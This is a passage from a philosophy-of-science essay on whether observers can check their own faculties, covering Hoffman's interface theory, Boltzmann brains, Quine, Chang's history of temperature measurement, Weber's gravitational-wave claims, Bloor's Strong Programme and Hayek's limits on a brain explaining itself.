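| Green | 3 g (60%), 4 g (40%) | 6 | 6.8 |

The "truth" animal chooses red, and the "fitness" animal chooses green and does better. The theorem generalises this. If an animal can distinguish |*X*| perceptual states, then across all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities, the fitness strategy strictly beats the truth strategy with a probability of at least

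(|*X*| − 3)/(|*X*| − 1).

The formula gives 0.8 for 11 states and about 0.9999998 for ten million. *Further N-Frame networking dynamics of conscious observer-self agents*, which adopts Hoffman's theory, gives the single-celled *Euglena* as an example of a two-state organism. For two states the formula gives −1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about *Euglena*.

The proof may be sound, but the losing "truth" strategy is a strange choice to represent truth, because it discards what it knows about its own uncertainty. An animal that kept the whole range of probabilities and worked out its average payoff would make exactly the same choices as the "fitness" animal, because that calculation is the fitness strategy. The winner must therefore act as if it knew how probable each state of the world is, given the signal. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), a study of how bees and bats represent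 space, similarly objects that fitness needs truth in some tasks, although a short cut will do in others. *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) dismisses the basic result as circular, on the grounds that evolution by definition favours whatever improves fitness.

The theorem also depends on assumptions about payoffs. It counts all payoff functions, including highly irregular ones, and the payoffs in nature may not be a typical sample. Payoffs also change. An animal may want food in the morning and shelter at night, and a signal that means only "good to eat" won't help it find a cave. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) used evolutionary simulations to argue that an inflexible perceptual system has to produce accurate representations when goals are flexible.

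If Hoffman is right, the fossils, finches and DNA from which biologists learned about evolution are all icons. Critics say he has therefore discredited the evidence for the theory he relies on. Hoffman replies that his argument needs only the abstract core of that theory, often called universal Darwinism: some things make copies of themselves, the copies vary, and some variants leave more copies than others. This core doesn't require fossils and finches to exist as we see them. He also restricts his claim to perception and thinks that selection gives some support to our grasp of logic and mathematics, so he can prove his theorem without relying on perception.

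This protects the theorem but not its application to us. Mathematics can show what happens to copies that vary, but Hoffman also needs evidence that human perception arose from such a process, and that evidence comes through the senses. He can have it if the icons preserve facts about which things vary and which leave more copies, just as Russell's physicist could have her thermometer. But then perception does get some of the world's structure right, which Hoffman's collaborators often deny. *Interfacing consciousness* puts the probability that the symmetries we see are really in the world at "almost certainly zero". If perception is that unreliable, we have no reason to think that anything has ever evolved.

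Hoffman could retreat to a reductio in Russell's style, arguing that if we evolved as biologists say, then our perceptions do not match reality, so nobody can cite evolution as a reason to trust them. *Fusions of Consciousness* attacks this use of evolution when it rejects the common assumption that animals that see more accurately must be fitter. Because the argument is conditional, it does not undermine itself, but it does not establish the interface theory either.

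### Boltzmann brains

The most extreme case comes from cosmology. In a gas at an even temperature, particles occasionally fall into an orderly arrangement by chance. Given enough time, they will form anything, including a brain with a lifetime of false memories, and then drift apart again. Physicists call this a Boltzmann brain, after Ludwig Boltzmann, who considered whether our region of the universe might be a fluctuation of this kind. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll, 2017) estimates that they would appear in the cold, nearly empty space of the far future at a rate of e to the power −10⁶⁶, a number so small that the choice of units doesn't matter. A universe that lasts only as long as ours has so far will contain practically none, but one that lasts for e to the power 10¹²² seconds will contain about e to the power 10¹²² of them, compared with at most 10¹²⁴ ordinary observers.

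The cosmological model that best fits current data arguably describes a long-lived universe. If so, nearly everyone with your exact experiences and apparent memories is a Boltzmann brain, or a slightly larger fluctuation that includes some surroundings. Carroll argues that you can't rule this out by looking again at the microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, to see whether its pattern vanishes as a chance one should. In such a universe, most observers who remember having checked are fluctuations too.

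Carroll objects that this conclusion undermines its own support. People believe the model because they remember physics lessons and telescope data, but a Boltzmann brain's memories have no connection to real lessons or data. He calls such a theory cognitively unstable: it cannot be both true and believed with good reason. He recommends giving any theory of this kind a prior probability of zero, or very nearly zero.

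An older, standard argument for the same hypothesis has a similar flaw. The laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time, so according to this argument entropy, a measure of disorder, was probably higher in the past, which would make our records of an orderly past flukes. But *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument* (2024) points out that every process that makes records reliable depends on entropy having been lower in the past. Without reliable records, nobody would know the laws of motion. The paper adds that this refutes the argument for Boltzmann brains but does not show that we are not Boltzmann brains.

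Carroll's diagnosis has wide support, but his remedy is more doubtful. A theory can be impossible to support with evidence without being absurd. Maggiani, in *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, reports an example from the philosopher Matthew Kotzen, in which a group of conspirators manipulates all of your evidence, including your evidence about them. He also reports a stranger objection from an earlier draft by Elga, in which people build a machine that will create a multitude of deceived, simulated observers if and only if its sensors detect a nuclear war. Carroll's rule seems to exclude any future in which deceived observers outnumber the rest. Building the machine could therefore make people almost certain that either there will be no nuclear war or something will mysteriously stop the machine from working.

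Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, argues that no special rule is necessary. Let there be *N*ₒ possible orderly experiences, like yours, and *N*ᴅ disorderly ones. Ordinary observers have only orderly experiences, so a theory without Boltzmann brains gives yours a probability of 1/*N*ₒ. Boltzmann brains have experiences of every kind, so a theory on which they vastly outnumber everyone else gives yours a probability of about 1/(*N*ₒ + *N*ᴅ). Your experience therefore favours the theory without them by a factor of

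1 + *N*ᴅ/*N*ₒ.

Page expects the ratio of disorderly experiences to orderly ones to be enormous.

The calculation treats you as a random draw from all the observers in the universe, which Carroll rejects. Suppose biochemists thought there was a 50% chance that 10¹² intelligent creatures live in Jupiter's atmosphere. If you were a random draw, the fact that you are human would cut that chance to less than 1%, even though no one had looked at Jupiter. Carroll prefers to compare you only with observers who have exactly your data. Under that rule, the disorderly experiences of other brains no longer count against the theory, and Page's factor disappears. Elga admits that his own treatment assumes a rule close to Page's, and that philosophers disagree about which rule is right.

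With that assumption, Elga denies that there is any instability. He treats seeming to have cosmological data like seeming to read "Labelscramble", where you ask which hypothesis makes the experience most probable. On the most plausible numbers, he thinks, you should conclude that you are an ordinary human in a universe too small for Boltzmann brains. If that hypothesis fits your experience very badly, you should suspect that something is wrong without settling on Boltzmann brains as the explanation. Even if the numbers did favour Boltzmann brains, there would be no instability, because your reason for thinking that you are one would not depend on your being an ordinary human.

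Elga models a person who starts with sensible probabilities and updates them correctly. According to Carroll, someone who thinks she is a fluctuation should also distrust her reasoning, because her sense of having worked something out may be another accident. She can still use Elga's clue if the theory discredits only her perception and memory, but if it also discredits her reasoning, she can't trust what she concludes from the clue.

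Both sides can agree that telescope data do not support the theory in the usual way. *A Bayesian analysis of self-undermining arguments in physics* (Wallace, 2023) distinguishes primary evidence, which bears directly on a theory, from proximal evidence, largely the records and testimony through which we learn of the primary evidence. If most observers are Boltzmann brains, the records are no guide to what any telescope detected, so they cannot supply the primary evidence for the theory.

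It is less clear what cosmologists should do about this. Carroll wants them to change the model or look for a better one. Maggiani would keep it as an approximation that holds for the times we can study but should not be extended to the extremely distant future. Saad, in *Lessons from the Void*, notes that physics alone does not imply that a chance copy of a brain would be conscious, and explores theories of consciousness on which it would not be. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the number of Boltzmann brains in a model is no reason to reject it. According to the paper, an observer with no built-in preference among hypotheses would have to conclude that she is probably a Boltzmann brain, even in a universe that contains none. An observer with a suitable preference would reason normally even in a universe full of them.

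## How science tests instruments and theories without an outside standard

Even an astronomer who cannot prove that she isn't a Boltzmann brain has to calibrate her telescope. She uses other instruments, and at some point somebody had to check those without a perfect one for comparison. The worry that our faculties may be faulty therefore has a practical counterpart in measurement, where people have sometimes improved an instrument without having a better one to compare it with.

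### Quine and the ship at sea

Otto Neurath compared scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea. As Stroud (1984) explains in *Naturalized Epistemology*, the sailors have no dry dock in which to lay a new keel and no better ship to move to. They can replace any plank, but only while they stand on others. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine was fond of this image and applied it to philosophers too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he denied that philosophy has an independent standpoint from which to judge the methods of science.

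Earlier philosophers had hoped to build science from the contents of sensation, so they could not use science to do it. Quine, in *Epistemology Naturalized*, gave up that hope and proposed to study knowledge as a natural phenomenon. In his proposal, a psychologist controls the light that reaches a person's eyes and records what the person says about the world. Quine calls the light a "meager input" and the description of a three-dimensional world a "torrential output". The theory of knowledge becomes the study of how people get from the input to the output.

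The psychologist is in the same position as the person she studies, because her beliefs about lamps and eyes also come from meager sensory input. The theory of knowledge is part of science, but science, including psychology, is itself something people have constructed from the stimulation of their senses. Quine calls this reciprocal containment. He grants that it sounds circular, but he thinks the circle is harmless once nobody is trying to deduce science from sense data. He wants only to understand science, and he does not require that understanding to be any better than science itself.

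Science still needs observations that people with different theories can accept. A physicist sees an X-ray tube where a novice sees a glass and metal object full of wires. Quine therefore defines an observation sentence as one on which all speakers of a language give the same verdict when they receive the same stimulation. "That is an X-ray tube" can count as one among physicists but not among people in general. Scientists can use observation sentences to settle disagreements, but the shared verdicts could still be false, since everyone may be subject to the same illusion.

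A common objection is that psychology can't do the job of a theory of knowledge. *Traditional Epistemology and Epistemology Naturalized* credits Jaegwon Kim with the best-known version, that psychology can only describe how people form beliefs. A psychologist could explain why Roxanne trusts her fuel gauge and why a mechanic trusts his dipstick without saying that the mechanic has the better reason. Quine later answered that such judgements belong to a kind of engineering, because science can show which methods work for making predictions. *How to Read "Epistemology Naturalized"* calls the usual interpretation, that he meant to hand the whole subject over to psychologists, "wholly mistaken".

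The engineering answer deals well with Roxanne, whose procedure cannot help her predict when the car will stop. But it assumes that methods that worked in the past will keep working, and Quine himself conceded that justifying this assumption by appeal to natural selection would be circular.

Stroud makes a different objection, that Quine has not answered the question philosophers were asking. He imagines a man in a locked room who sees the outside world only on television screens. The man can't tell whether the screens show what is really there, and watching for longer won't help. Quine replies that the worry comes from science, because we know about illusions only by knowing something about bodies and light. He argues that if the sceptic may use science to raise the doubt, we may use it to answer him, and he calls refusing to do so "needless logical timidity".

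However, Quine also admits that a sceptic may assume science in order to refute it. Stroud thinks this gives the sceptic everything he needs:

1. Suppose that science gives us knowledge of the world.
2. According to science, all we receive from the world is a few small effects on our sense organs.
3. Very different worlds could have produced the same effects, so we can't tell which one we live in.
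4. Therefore science does not give us knowledge of the world.

Someone who has accepted the fourth step cannot use physiology to answer the doubt, because she has just given up physiology too. Russell's argument against naive realism has this form, and Stroud is right that the doubt's origin in science doesn't block it. The argument is open to question at its third step. Other worlds might have produced the same effects, but that rules out knowledge only if an observer must first show that her senses are reliable, which externalists deny.

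Stroud does not object to the scientific study of perception, so a laboratory could adopt Quine's programme whichever of them is right. But in practice its scientists would still need some way to tell whether a new instrument or theory is better than the old one, and they have only their other instruments and theories to judge it by.

### Finding a good thermometer without a good thermometer

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang describes how people solved that difficulty for thermometers. A column of liquid in a glass tube shows only how far the liquid has expanded. To turn this into a temperature, you have to know how expansion depends on temperature. You could measure the liquid's volume at a series of known temperatures, but only with a thermometer you already trusted. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, where "nomic" means "concerning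 laws of nature".

Instrument makers faced this problem. NYU lecture notes on the book give readings for thermometers containing three different liquids. Each thermometer is marked 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at the boiling point, with equal divisions between them.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

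The three thermometers agree at both ends of the scale because their makers set them that way. In between they disagree, so if temperature is a real property with one value at a time, at most one of the three can be right.

People could start from their sense that some things were hotter than others, but this sense is not very consistent. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope, which is a thermometer without a numbered scale, shows a single level in the same water. But people first trusted thermoscopes because the liquid rose when things felt hotter, so it may seem odd that they then believed the instrument over their hands.

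Chang explains this with his principle of respect, under which a new standard must agree with the old one in most cases but may overrule it in some. Bodily sensation had authority only because it was the standard people already had. Thermoscopes agreed with it well enough to gain some of that authority. They also made finer distinctions and did not assign two temperatures to one bowl of water.

A thermoscope has no numbered scale, but people can use it to find fixed points by checking whether its liquid returns to the same mark each time they put it in melting ice or boiling water. The temperature of boiling water proved less steady than people had assumed, because water with little dissolved air can heat well past its usual boiling point before it bubbles. The temperature of the steam above it was steadier. Two reliable points were enough to define a scale, but they did not determine how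 to assign temperatures between them.

In the eighteenth century the Swiss scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which thermometer liquid was most accurate by mixing hot and cold water. He expected equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees to make water at 50, and mercury came closer to the expected figures than other liquids. But De Luc had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat anywhere on the scale. Critics doubted this assumption, which nobody could test without a thermometer.

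The French physicist Victor Regnault avoided such assumptions in the 1840s. He required only that thermometers of one type should agree with one another, a condition he called comparability. Suppose a reading *r* depends on the temperature *T* and on some other feature *p* that ought not to matter, such as the kind of glass:

*r* = *f*(*T*, *p*).

If two thermometers that are built differently give different readings in the same bath, at least one must be wrong. Regnault could see this without knowing the true temperature. Mercury thermometers failed this test because different kinds of glass expand differently, which pushed their readings several degrees apart at high temperatures. Air thermometers did better, because he could change the density of the air inside and get almost the same readings.

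Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes comparability as a minimal condition for treating something as a measurable quantity. Comparability doesn't prove accuracy, because air thermometers that all distorted the temperature in the same way would still agree perfectly, like the observer who judged every photograph by hairstyle. Regnault showed that the readings depended on little besides temperature, but not that equal steps on the scale were equal steps in temperature. According to the NYU notes, his comparisons reached only about 340°C. He could always have thought of another feature to vary, so he eventually had to judge that he had tested enough.

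To measure higher temperatures than this, people had to look for agreement between quite different methods. The potter Josiah Wedgwood estimated the heat of furnaces from how much small pieces of clay shrank in them, and his figures were far too high. His critics timed how long hot objects took to cool, or measured how much air expanded. According to the notes, Chang thinks each of these standards was as poorly established as Wedgwood's own, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. This agreement mattered a good deal because there is no obvious reason why an error in timing a cooling object would match an error in measuring a volume of air.

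The Scottish physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then gave a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance. An ideal engine that takes in heat *Q*₁ from a hot body and gives up heat *Q*₂ to a cold one satisfies

*T*₁/*T*₂ = *Q*₁/*Q*₂,

where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the absolute temperatures of the two bodies. Nobody can build an ideal engine. However, the theory also specifies how an ideal gas would behave, and experiments can show how far real air departs from it. A physicist can then correct an air thermometer for the difference. To measure the departure at each temperature, though, she needs a thermometer, and the best one she has is the one she wants to correct.

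Some invented figures show why this is not hopeless. Suppose the correct temperature is the reading plus

0.0004 × *T* × (100 − *T*),

where *T* is the correct temperature itself. The thermometer reads 40. If we use 40 as a first guess at *T*, the correction is 0.96 and the next guess is 40.96. Using that in the formula gives 40.967, and further rounds make no difference to the third decimal place. It did no lasting harm to start from the wrong number. But if the coefficient had been 0.0008, the guesses would have settled just as neatly on 41.948. The fact that the guesses converge therefore does not show that the formula is correct. A better test is to repeat the work with a different gas, which needs a different correction but should lead to the same temperature.

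Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they cannot fully justify, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. This makes Neurath's picture more useful because it explains how the sailors can tell that a new plank is an improvement. A new standard is better if it does most of what the old one did, removes some of its inconsistencies and makes finer work possible. A researcher who follows Chang can begin without justifying her starting point, but she has to vary the things that shouldn't matter and be willing to let the new standard overrule the old one.

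No one seriously disputes that temperature measurement has improved. Its history also bears directly on self-reference, because the first standard was the human sense of hot and cold. People used that sense to choose the instruments that later showed where it was wrong.

### Weber's gravitational waves

Regnault's method worked partly because everyone agreed that there was something to measure. Physicists disagreed about that around 1970, when Joseph Weber, an American physicist, claimed to have detected gravitational waves, which are tiny disturbances of space that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. Weber expected them to make a large metal bar vibrate very slightly. Six other experiments did not detect gravitational waves.

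In 1972 the sociologist Harry Collins began interviewing the physicists involved. *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2018) restates the argument he drew from this work. Experiments of this kind depend on skills that nobody can write down completely, so the only reliable way to tell whether someone has done one properly is to look at the result. But the physicists disagreed about what the right result was. If the waves were reaching the earth, a good detector would have found them and the six others were bad, and if they weren't, Weber's was bad. Collins calls this the experimenter's regress, and he thinks repeating the experiment could not by itself have ended it.

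The regress doesn't always arise. Collins also studied a physicist who had great difficulty building copies of a type of laser, although he was experienced and knew the experts. But a working laser of this type could vaporise concrete, so there was never any doubt about whether one worked. In a 2016 paper, Franklin and Collins quote Collins's remark that here "the circle was readily broken".

Allan Franklin, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science, thinks that physicists broke it in Weber's case too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), Weber's critics exchanged data and computer programs and confirmed one another's analyses. Weber preferred a different method of analysis, so they applied his method to their own data and still found nothing. They also put artificial pulses of known energy into their detectors and detected them.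 Weber could not detect such pulses, nor could the critics when they used his method.

Weber had also made plain mistakes. An error in his program produced false coincidences between his two detectors. On another occasion he reported coincidences between two sets of data recorded four hours apart. Franklin concludes that the physicists made a reasoned judgement, even though they followed no formal rule about how many errors are too many.

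Collins replies in *Paper 3*, a note on his chapter about the episode, that the artificial pulses did not have to settle anything. They were electrical, and Weber could have refused to accept that they affected a detector as gravitational waves would. Franklin partly agrees, saying that the case is not typical. A physicist with a new spectrometer, for example, can first check that it reproduces the well-known spectrum of hydrogen, and few people would question that test.

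Collins seems right about the pulses, but his argument deals less well with the mistake about the times. To object to an artificial signal, Weber needed a view about what real gravitational waves were like. But whatever they are like, a detector should not find simultaneous events in recordings made four hours apart. The mistake was an accidental control, a test on data with nothing to find. Weber could still have dismissed it as a single slip, so it did not force anyone to give up his results, but it did show that his method could produce a signal from noise alone.

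One of Weber's critics described a possible reason to Collins, although he had not seen it himself. Weber was said to try perhaps twelve ways of defining a signal and twenty thresholds on the same data, and to stop when a peak appeared. Physicists had long treated an effect as interesting if chance alone would produce one as large only 0.27% of the time. With 240 independent attempts, the chance of at least one such effect in pure noise is

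1 − 0.9973²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.48.

Attempts on the same data are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still far above 0.27%. If the story is accurate, Weber's method was close to the no-lose investigations that Titelbaum objects to. Choosing the analysis before looking at the data would have prevented this, and Weber could have done that without knowing whether gravitational waves existed.

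Physicists later made such checks routine. The groups that run the huge modern detectors have arranged for colleagues to insert fake signals secretly, so that everyone else has to decide what they have found before learning whether a signal was fake. Collins watched two of these exercises and says that even then the data alone did not settle the conclusion, because the analysis rested on assumptions that nobody could prove by calculation. He is right, but the exercise still tests those assumptions, because the team's conclusion can turn out to be wrong.

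In September 2015 the detectors picked up a signal that physicists, and Collins too, soon accepted as a real gravitational wave. As a sociologist, he still won't explain their agreement by saying that the waves are real, because he wants to know how people came to agree and thinks that answer would end the inquiry too early. He adds that physicists can now judge a detector by whether it finds the waves, which nobody could do in Weber's time. So the regress affects a field most when it is new.

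In their joint paper, Collins and Franklin no longer disagree about deep principles, only about methods and what particular people intended. Collins still thinks that one physicist's determined campaign did much to turn opinion against Weber, while Franklin credits the evidence. Both could be partly right, since a campaign can work by drawing attention to good evidence.

### Sociologists who explain themselves

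Collins refused to explain a belief by its truth, and the philosopher and sociologist David Bloor made a similar refusal a principle of his Strong Programme, which he set out in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). Timur lists the programme's four requirements in *Reflexivity, Relativism, and Self-Refutation*. Explanations of scientific belief should be causal. They should be impartial, so that true beliefs need explaining as much as false ones, and symmetrical, so that the same types of cause explain both. They should also be reflexive, applying in principle to sociology itself. Otherwise, Bloor wrote, sociology would be "a standing refutation of its own theories".

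Critics replied that the last requirement has that effect. They argued that if beliefs with social causes must be false, and Bloor's belief in the Strong Programme has social causes, then the programme is false. Bloor rejected the first premise because having a cause does not make a belief true or false. He pointed to research in which a certain amount of hunger or anxiety helped people learn.

This is a good answer to that objection. A physicist's training causes her to read a thermometer correctly, and we trust her more because of it. A cause undermines a belief if it would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. Bloor's programme allows for this distinction, because he expected other causes, which may include the level of the mercury, to operate alongside social ones.

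A more serious charge is that relativism undermines itself. If every standard of truth belongs to some culture, so that nothing is true except relative to a culture, then this claim is also true only relative to a culture, and there seem to be no grounds for asserting it. The philosopher Mary Hesse stated this objection and tried to answer it by arguing that the critic still demands absolute grounds, which the relativist has given up. In a culture that accepts the claim, it is true by local standards, and that is all she means by "true".

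Robert Nola objected that "this is true relative to that culture" is itself an absolute claim. Hesse could reply that this claim is also true only relative to a culture, and give the same reply each time he repeats the objection. She could do this without contradicting herself, but she would never give someone from another culture a reason to agree with her.

Timur agrees with Nola about relativism but argues that it is unrelated to reflexivity. A sociologist's belief can have causes without being only "true for her". That seems right, so Bloor can keep reflexivity, his fourth requirement, even if relativism fails.

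It is not clear how much relativism Bloor wanted. In an interview with Briatte (2007), he says that relativism is the denial of absolute knowledge, meaning that theories are approximate, partial and open to revision. He rejects the view that all beliefs are equally valid and asks only for equal curiosity about true and false ones. *The social construction of social constructionism* (1994) criticizes him for later defending much weaker claims than those in the original manifesto. The weaker version at least escapes the paradox, because the claim that all human claims are open to revision can itself be open to revision.

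For a working sociologist, the programme means investigating why scientists accepted a successful theory, and not only why they believed a failed one. This did open up a field of research. Fuller, in *Critical Notice*, says that the quarrel with philosophers was unproductive as a debate but led to a "methodologically fruitful response". The credit seems to belong to impartiality and symmetry, however. It is much harder to name a finding that changed because a sociologist applied the programme to herself. (Hayek rejected the sociology of knowledge altogether, on the grounds that a mind cannot fully explain its own particular beliefs.)

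Steve Woolgar and Malcolm Ashmore, two British sociologists, thought their colleagues mentioned reflexivity and then carried on as before. They used it as a method, writing texts that kept drawing attention to how the author had put them together. Ashmore's book *The Reflexive Thesis* (1989) includes an invented lecture and an encyclopedia of reflexivity.

Ashmore examined Collins's claim that other sociologists had replicated his findings about replication. If repeating an experiment can't settle whether gravitational waves exist, it is hard to see why repeating a case study should settle how physicists behave. Collins can answer that he said only that replication is not enough on its own. But the objection was fair, and it suggests that researchers should hold their own evidence to the standard they apply to the people they study.

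The unusual ways of writing are harder to defend. Readers who know how an author put a text together may be less easily fooled, but that doesn't make the text more accurate. An author who admits to shaping her account has also shaped the admission. Lohkivi (1998) finds that sociologists in this field tend to be inconsistent in one of two ways. Some limit relativism to certain levels of inquiry, and others apply it to everything but quietly assume something else when they do empirical work. No well-established result in the study of science seems to have come from the unusual ways of writing themselves.

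The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu saw a more ordinary use for reflexivity. He thought researchers should study their own social position because it might distort their results, much as a physicist looks for sources of error in her apparatus. He was a French professor himself, and in *Homo Academicus* (1984) he applied his usual statistical methods to French professors. He was less concerned with researchers' private feelings than with what they had in common, such as careers to protect and the leisure to treat other people's lives as puzzles.

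That leisure can lead anthropologists to draw up rules that fit what people do and then wrongly suppose that people are following them. Bourdieu studied marriage among the Kabyle in Algeria and also in the region of south-western France where he had grown up. He knew from experience that families in his home region made the best match they could with the land, money and children they had, rather than simply obeying rules of kinship. He came to think that the Kabyle did much the same, and wrote about strategies where anthropologists had written about rules.

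This is the best evidence in this group that reflexivity improved a result, though it isn't conclusive, since someone else might have reached the same view by carefully comparing the stated rules with the actual marriages. But the self-examination gave him a specific suspicion to test against records of who had married whom. Merely acknowledging that he was a professor would have been of little use. Sociologists who check their own positions may also share a blind spot with every colleague who reviews the check.

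### Observers inside the theory

Cybernetics is the study of systems that regulate themselves through feedback, as a thermostat does when it compares a room's temperature with a setting and turns the heating on or off. In the 1970s Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, distinguished the cybernetics of observed systems from the cybernetics of observing systems. The second kind, usually called second-order cybernetics, includes the person who describes the thermostat. She decided where the system ends and what it is for, and von Foerster thought a complete theory should account for her too.

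There is a modest version of this that physicists already practise. A thermometer changes the temperature of whatever it measures. Suppose that it takes as much heat to warm as 2 grams of water does, and that it goes into 100 grams of water at 60°C from a room at 20°C. If no heat escapes, both end up at

(100 × 60 + 2 × 20)/102 ≈ 59.2°C.

Someone who leaves the thermometer out of her theory will be wrong by 0.8 degrees. If she includes it, she can work backwards from the reading to the true temperature of 60 degrees. This correction treats the thermometer as one more physical object and doesn't require a new view of knowledge.

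The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana insisted that anything said is said by an observer. He also held that the nervous system is closed, meaning that its activity leads only to more of its own activity, and that the world can trigger changes in it but cannot give it information. In his view, an observer can therefore never compare her descriptions with a world that is independent of her.

He reached this view partly through experiments on colour vision. In the 1960s he and two colleagues had trouble matching the activity of cells in the retina with the wavelengths of the light falling on them. Matching it with the names people give to colours worked better. Their new method compared the activity of nerve cells with what the observer experiences, and not only with what a physicist measures. This was sensible, because the colour a surface appears to have depends on its surroundings as well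 as on the light it sends to the eye. But many scientists who study colour have done the same without believing that the nervous system is closed.

As with Hoffman's theory, we can ask whether the stronger doctrine undermines the observations it needs. Maturana could reply that his theory only organises observers' experience and was never meant to describe an independent world. But then it gives no reason to think that retinas existed before anyone described them, or that there is a nervous system for the theory to be about. If the recordings are evidence about real cells, as his comparison with colour names required, then the nervous system was open enough for him to learn about those cells.

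## Whether a brain is too complex to explain itself

A brain might be too complex for another brain to explain, even if the observer's eyes, memory and reasoning all work perfectly. According to a well-known saying, if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes* credits the saying to the physicist Emerson M. Pugh, around 1938, but the evidence is a footnote his son George published about forty years later.

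The saying assumes that a brain can understand only things less complex than itself. The failures of other animals do not establish this. A cat can't understand its own brain, but it can't understand a worm's far simpler brain either. Hayek tried to prove the assumption.

### Explaining as sorting

*The Sensory Order* (Hayek, 1952) starts from the theory that a brain classifies nerve impulses, treating them as alike or different according to the further impulses they set off. For Hayek, explaining something means building a model of it from such classes, to show what the result depends on and how it would change if the circumstances did. Explanation is therefore an elaborate kind of classification, so any limit on classification also limits explanation.

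Hayek measures an object's complexity by the number of properties the apparatus uses to classify it. Suppose a simple animal classifies whatever it meets by whether it is moving, whether it is edible, and whether it is bigger than the animal. Each object then has a complexity of three. But the animal has to respond differently to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of object, and Hayek takes this larger number as the complexity of the animal's apparatus. With *n* yes-or-no properties there are 2ⁿ kinds, so ten properties give 1,024.

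A second apparatus could classify the first by recording, for each of the 1,024 kinds, whether the first approaches or avoids things of that kind. It would then have to distinguish 2¹⁰²⁴ possible apparatuses, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. If a classifier must always be so much more complex than what it classifies, nothing can classify an apparatus as complex as itself. Hayek concludes that the human brain can never fully explain its own operations.

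Lewis writes in *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought* that Hayek had published a shorter version of the argument in 1943. Lewis calls the argument "computational" and finds its origin obscure. Hayek began comparing it to Gödel's incompleteness theorems only in 1962, so he probably didn't get the idea from them.

The weak point in Hayek's argument is how he measures complexity. For an object he counts properties, but for an apparatus he counts possible combinations of answers. An animal that distinguishes 1,024 kinds of object may need only ten yes-or-no detectors, because ten switches have 1,024 settings. If we count detectors, the animal has a complexity of ten, the same as the objects it sorts. Similarly, to record how the first apparatus responds to each of the 1,024 kinds, the second needs only 1,024 yes-or-no memory cells, even though those cells have 2¹⁰²⁴ possible contents.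 That is 128 bytes of memory, less than a single text message can hold.

The argument is partly right, because no system can store a complete table of its own behaviour. A memory of *m* cells can be in 2ᵐ states, and a table that lists the next state for each of them needs *m* × 2ᵐ cells, which is 10,240 for a memory of ten cells. But people seldom explain anything with a complete table. A table of the products of all pairs of nine-digit numbers would have about 8 × 10¹⁷ entries, while the rules for long multiplication, which produce them all, fit on a page. A description of a brain would no doubt be much longer than a page, but how much longer depends on how much regularity there is in brains, and counting combinations can't settle that.

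One of Hayek's own illustrations has a similar flaw. He imagines a calculator that can display nothing higher than 999,999,999. There are 500,000,000 pairs of different numbers that add up to that total, 499,999,999 pairs that add up to the number below it, and so on. The calculator can therefore do more sums than it can count on its display at once. But the number of such pairs is exactly 500,000,000², or 250,000,000,000,000,000, which the calculator could show in two parts of nine digits each.

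### What Hayek allows

Hayek thought that brain science could still provide what he called an explanation of the principle, an account of how a kind of thing works that does not predict each particular case. He distinguished this from a detailed explanation of a particular case. Many people know how a clock works without being able to say exactly how fast a given clock will run. A physicist may know everything about how waves form and still be unable to predict the shape of the next one at some spot on the ocean. The obstacle with waves is practical, and science can hope to keep reducing it. Hayek thought that we would never have more than an explanation of the principle for the brain, and he offered his own theory of the mind as one.

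He accepts that a more complex brain might explain ours, though it could not explain itself. He also accepts that people who understood the principle might build a machine that reproduced the action of a human brain and predicted what it would do. He compares this to building a calculator. Its makers cannot predict its answer to a new problem, but they know that the answer will follow from the rules they built in. In his view, explaining the brain is impossible only when the human brain itself does the classifying.

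If scientists may count the machine's predictions among their results, Hayek's argument does not rule out a detailed scientific explanation of a brain. It rules out only one person holding the whole explanation in her head, and probably no one can do that for a large passenger aircraft either. Hayek also compares one brain with one brain, although science is the work of many. By his own reasoning, a thousand neuroscientists working together might be complex enough to explain any one of their brains, even if they could not explain the whole group.

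### One question at a time

A single observer can also get round the limit by taking notes. Suppose she can consider only one yes-or-no question at a time, so that in Hayek's terms she distinguishes two classes. If she asks ten questions about an object and writes down the answers, her notes identify it as one of 1,024 kinds. Hayek's count limits what an apparatus can classify at once, without notes.

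Hayek may have overlooked this because he uses "explanation" ambiguously. In *Granice wyjaśnienia naukowego Część II*, a Polish study of the limits of scientific explanation, Gorazda (2013) notices that Hayek moves almost imperceptibly from a model inside someone's brain to a theory, a set of statements that people work out together. A brain may have to be more complex than any model it forms within itself, but a theory can be written down, and nobody needs to hold all of it in mind at once.

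In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that can imitate any other computing machine, including one with many more parts, if it has a description of that machine and enough paper tape. It can even imitate a machine of its own design. Imitating a more complex machine may take more tape and time, but the fixed mechanism stays the same size. Hayek's claim was about classification and prediction, and Turing's machine does both, although imitating a machine isn't the same as understanding it.

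Hayek rejected the idea that we might explain the mind one process at a time, because in his theory each mental process is defined by its relations to all the others. To explain the experience of red in purely physical terms, for example, we would have to explain how it differs from green and how it calls up memories of fire, then explain green and those memories in the same way, and so on until we had explained the whole mind.

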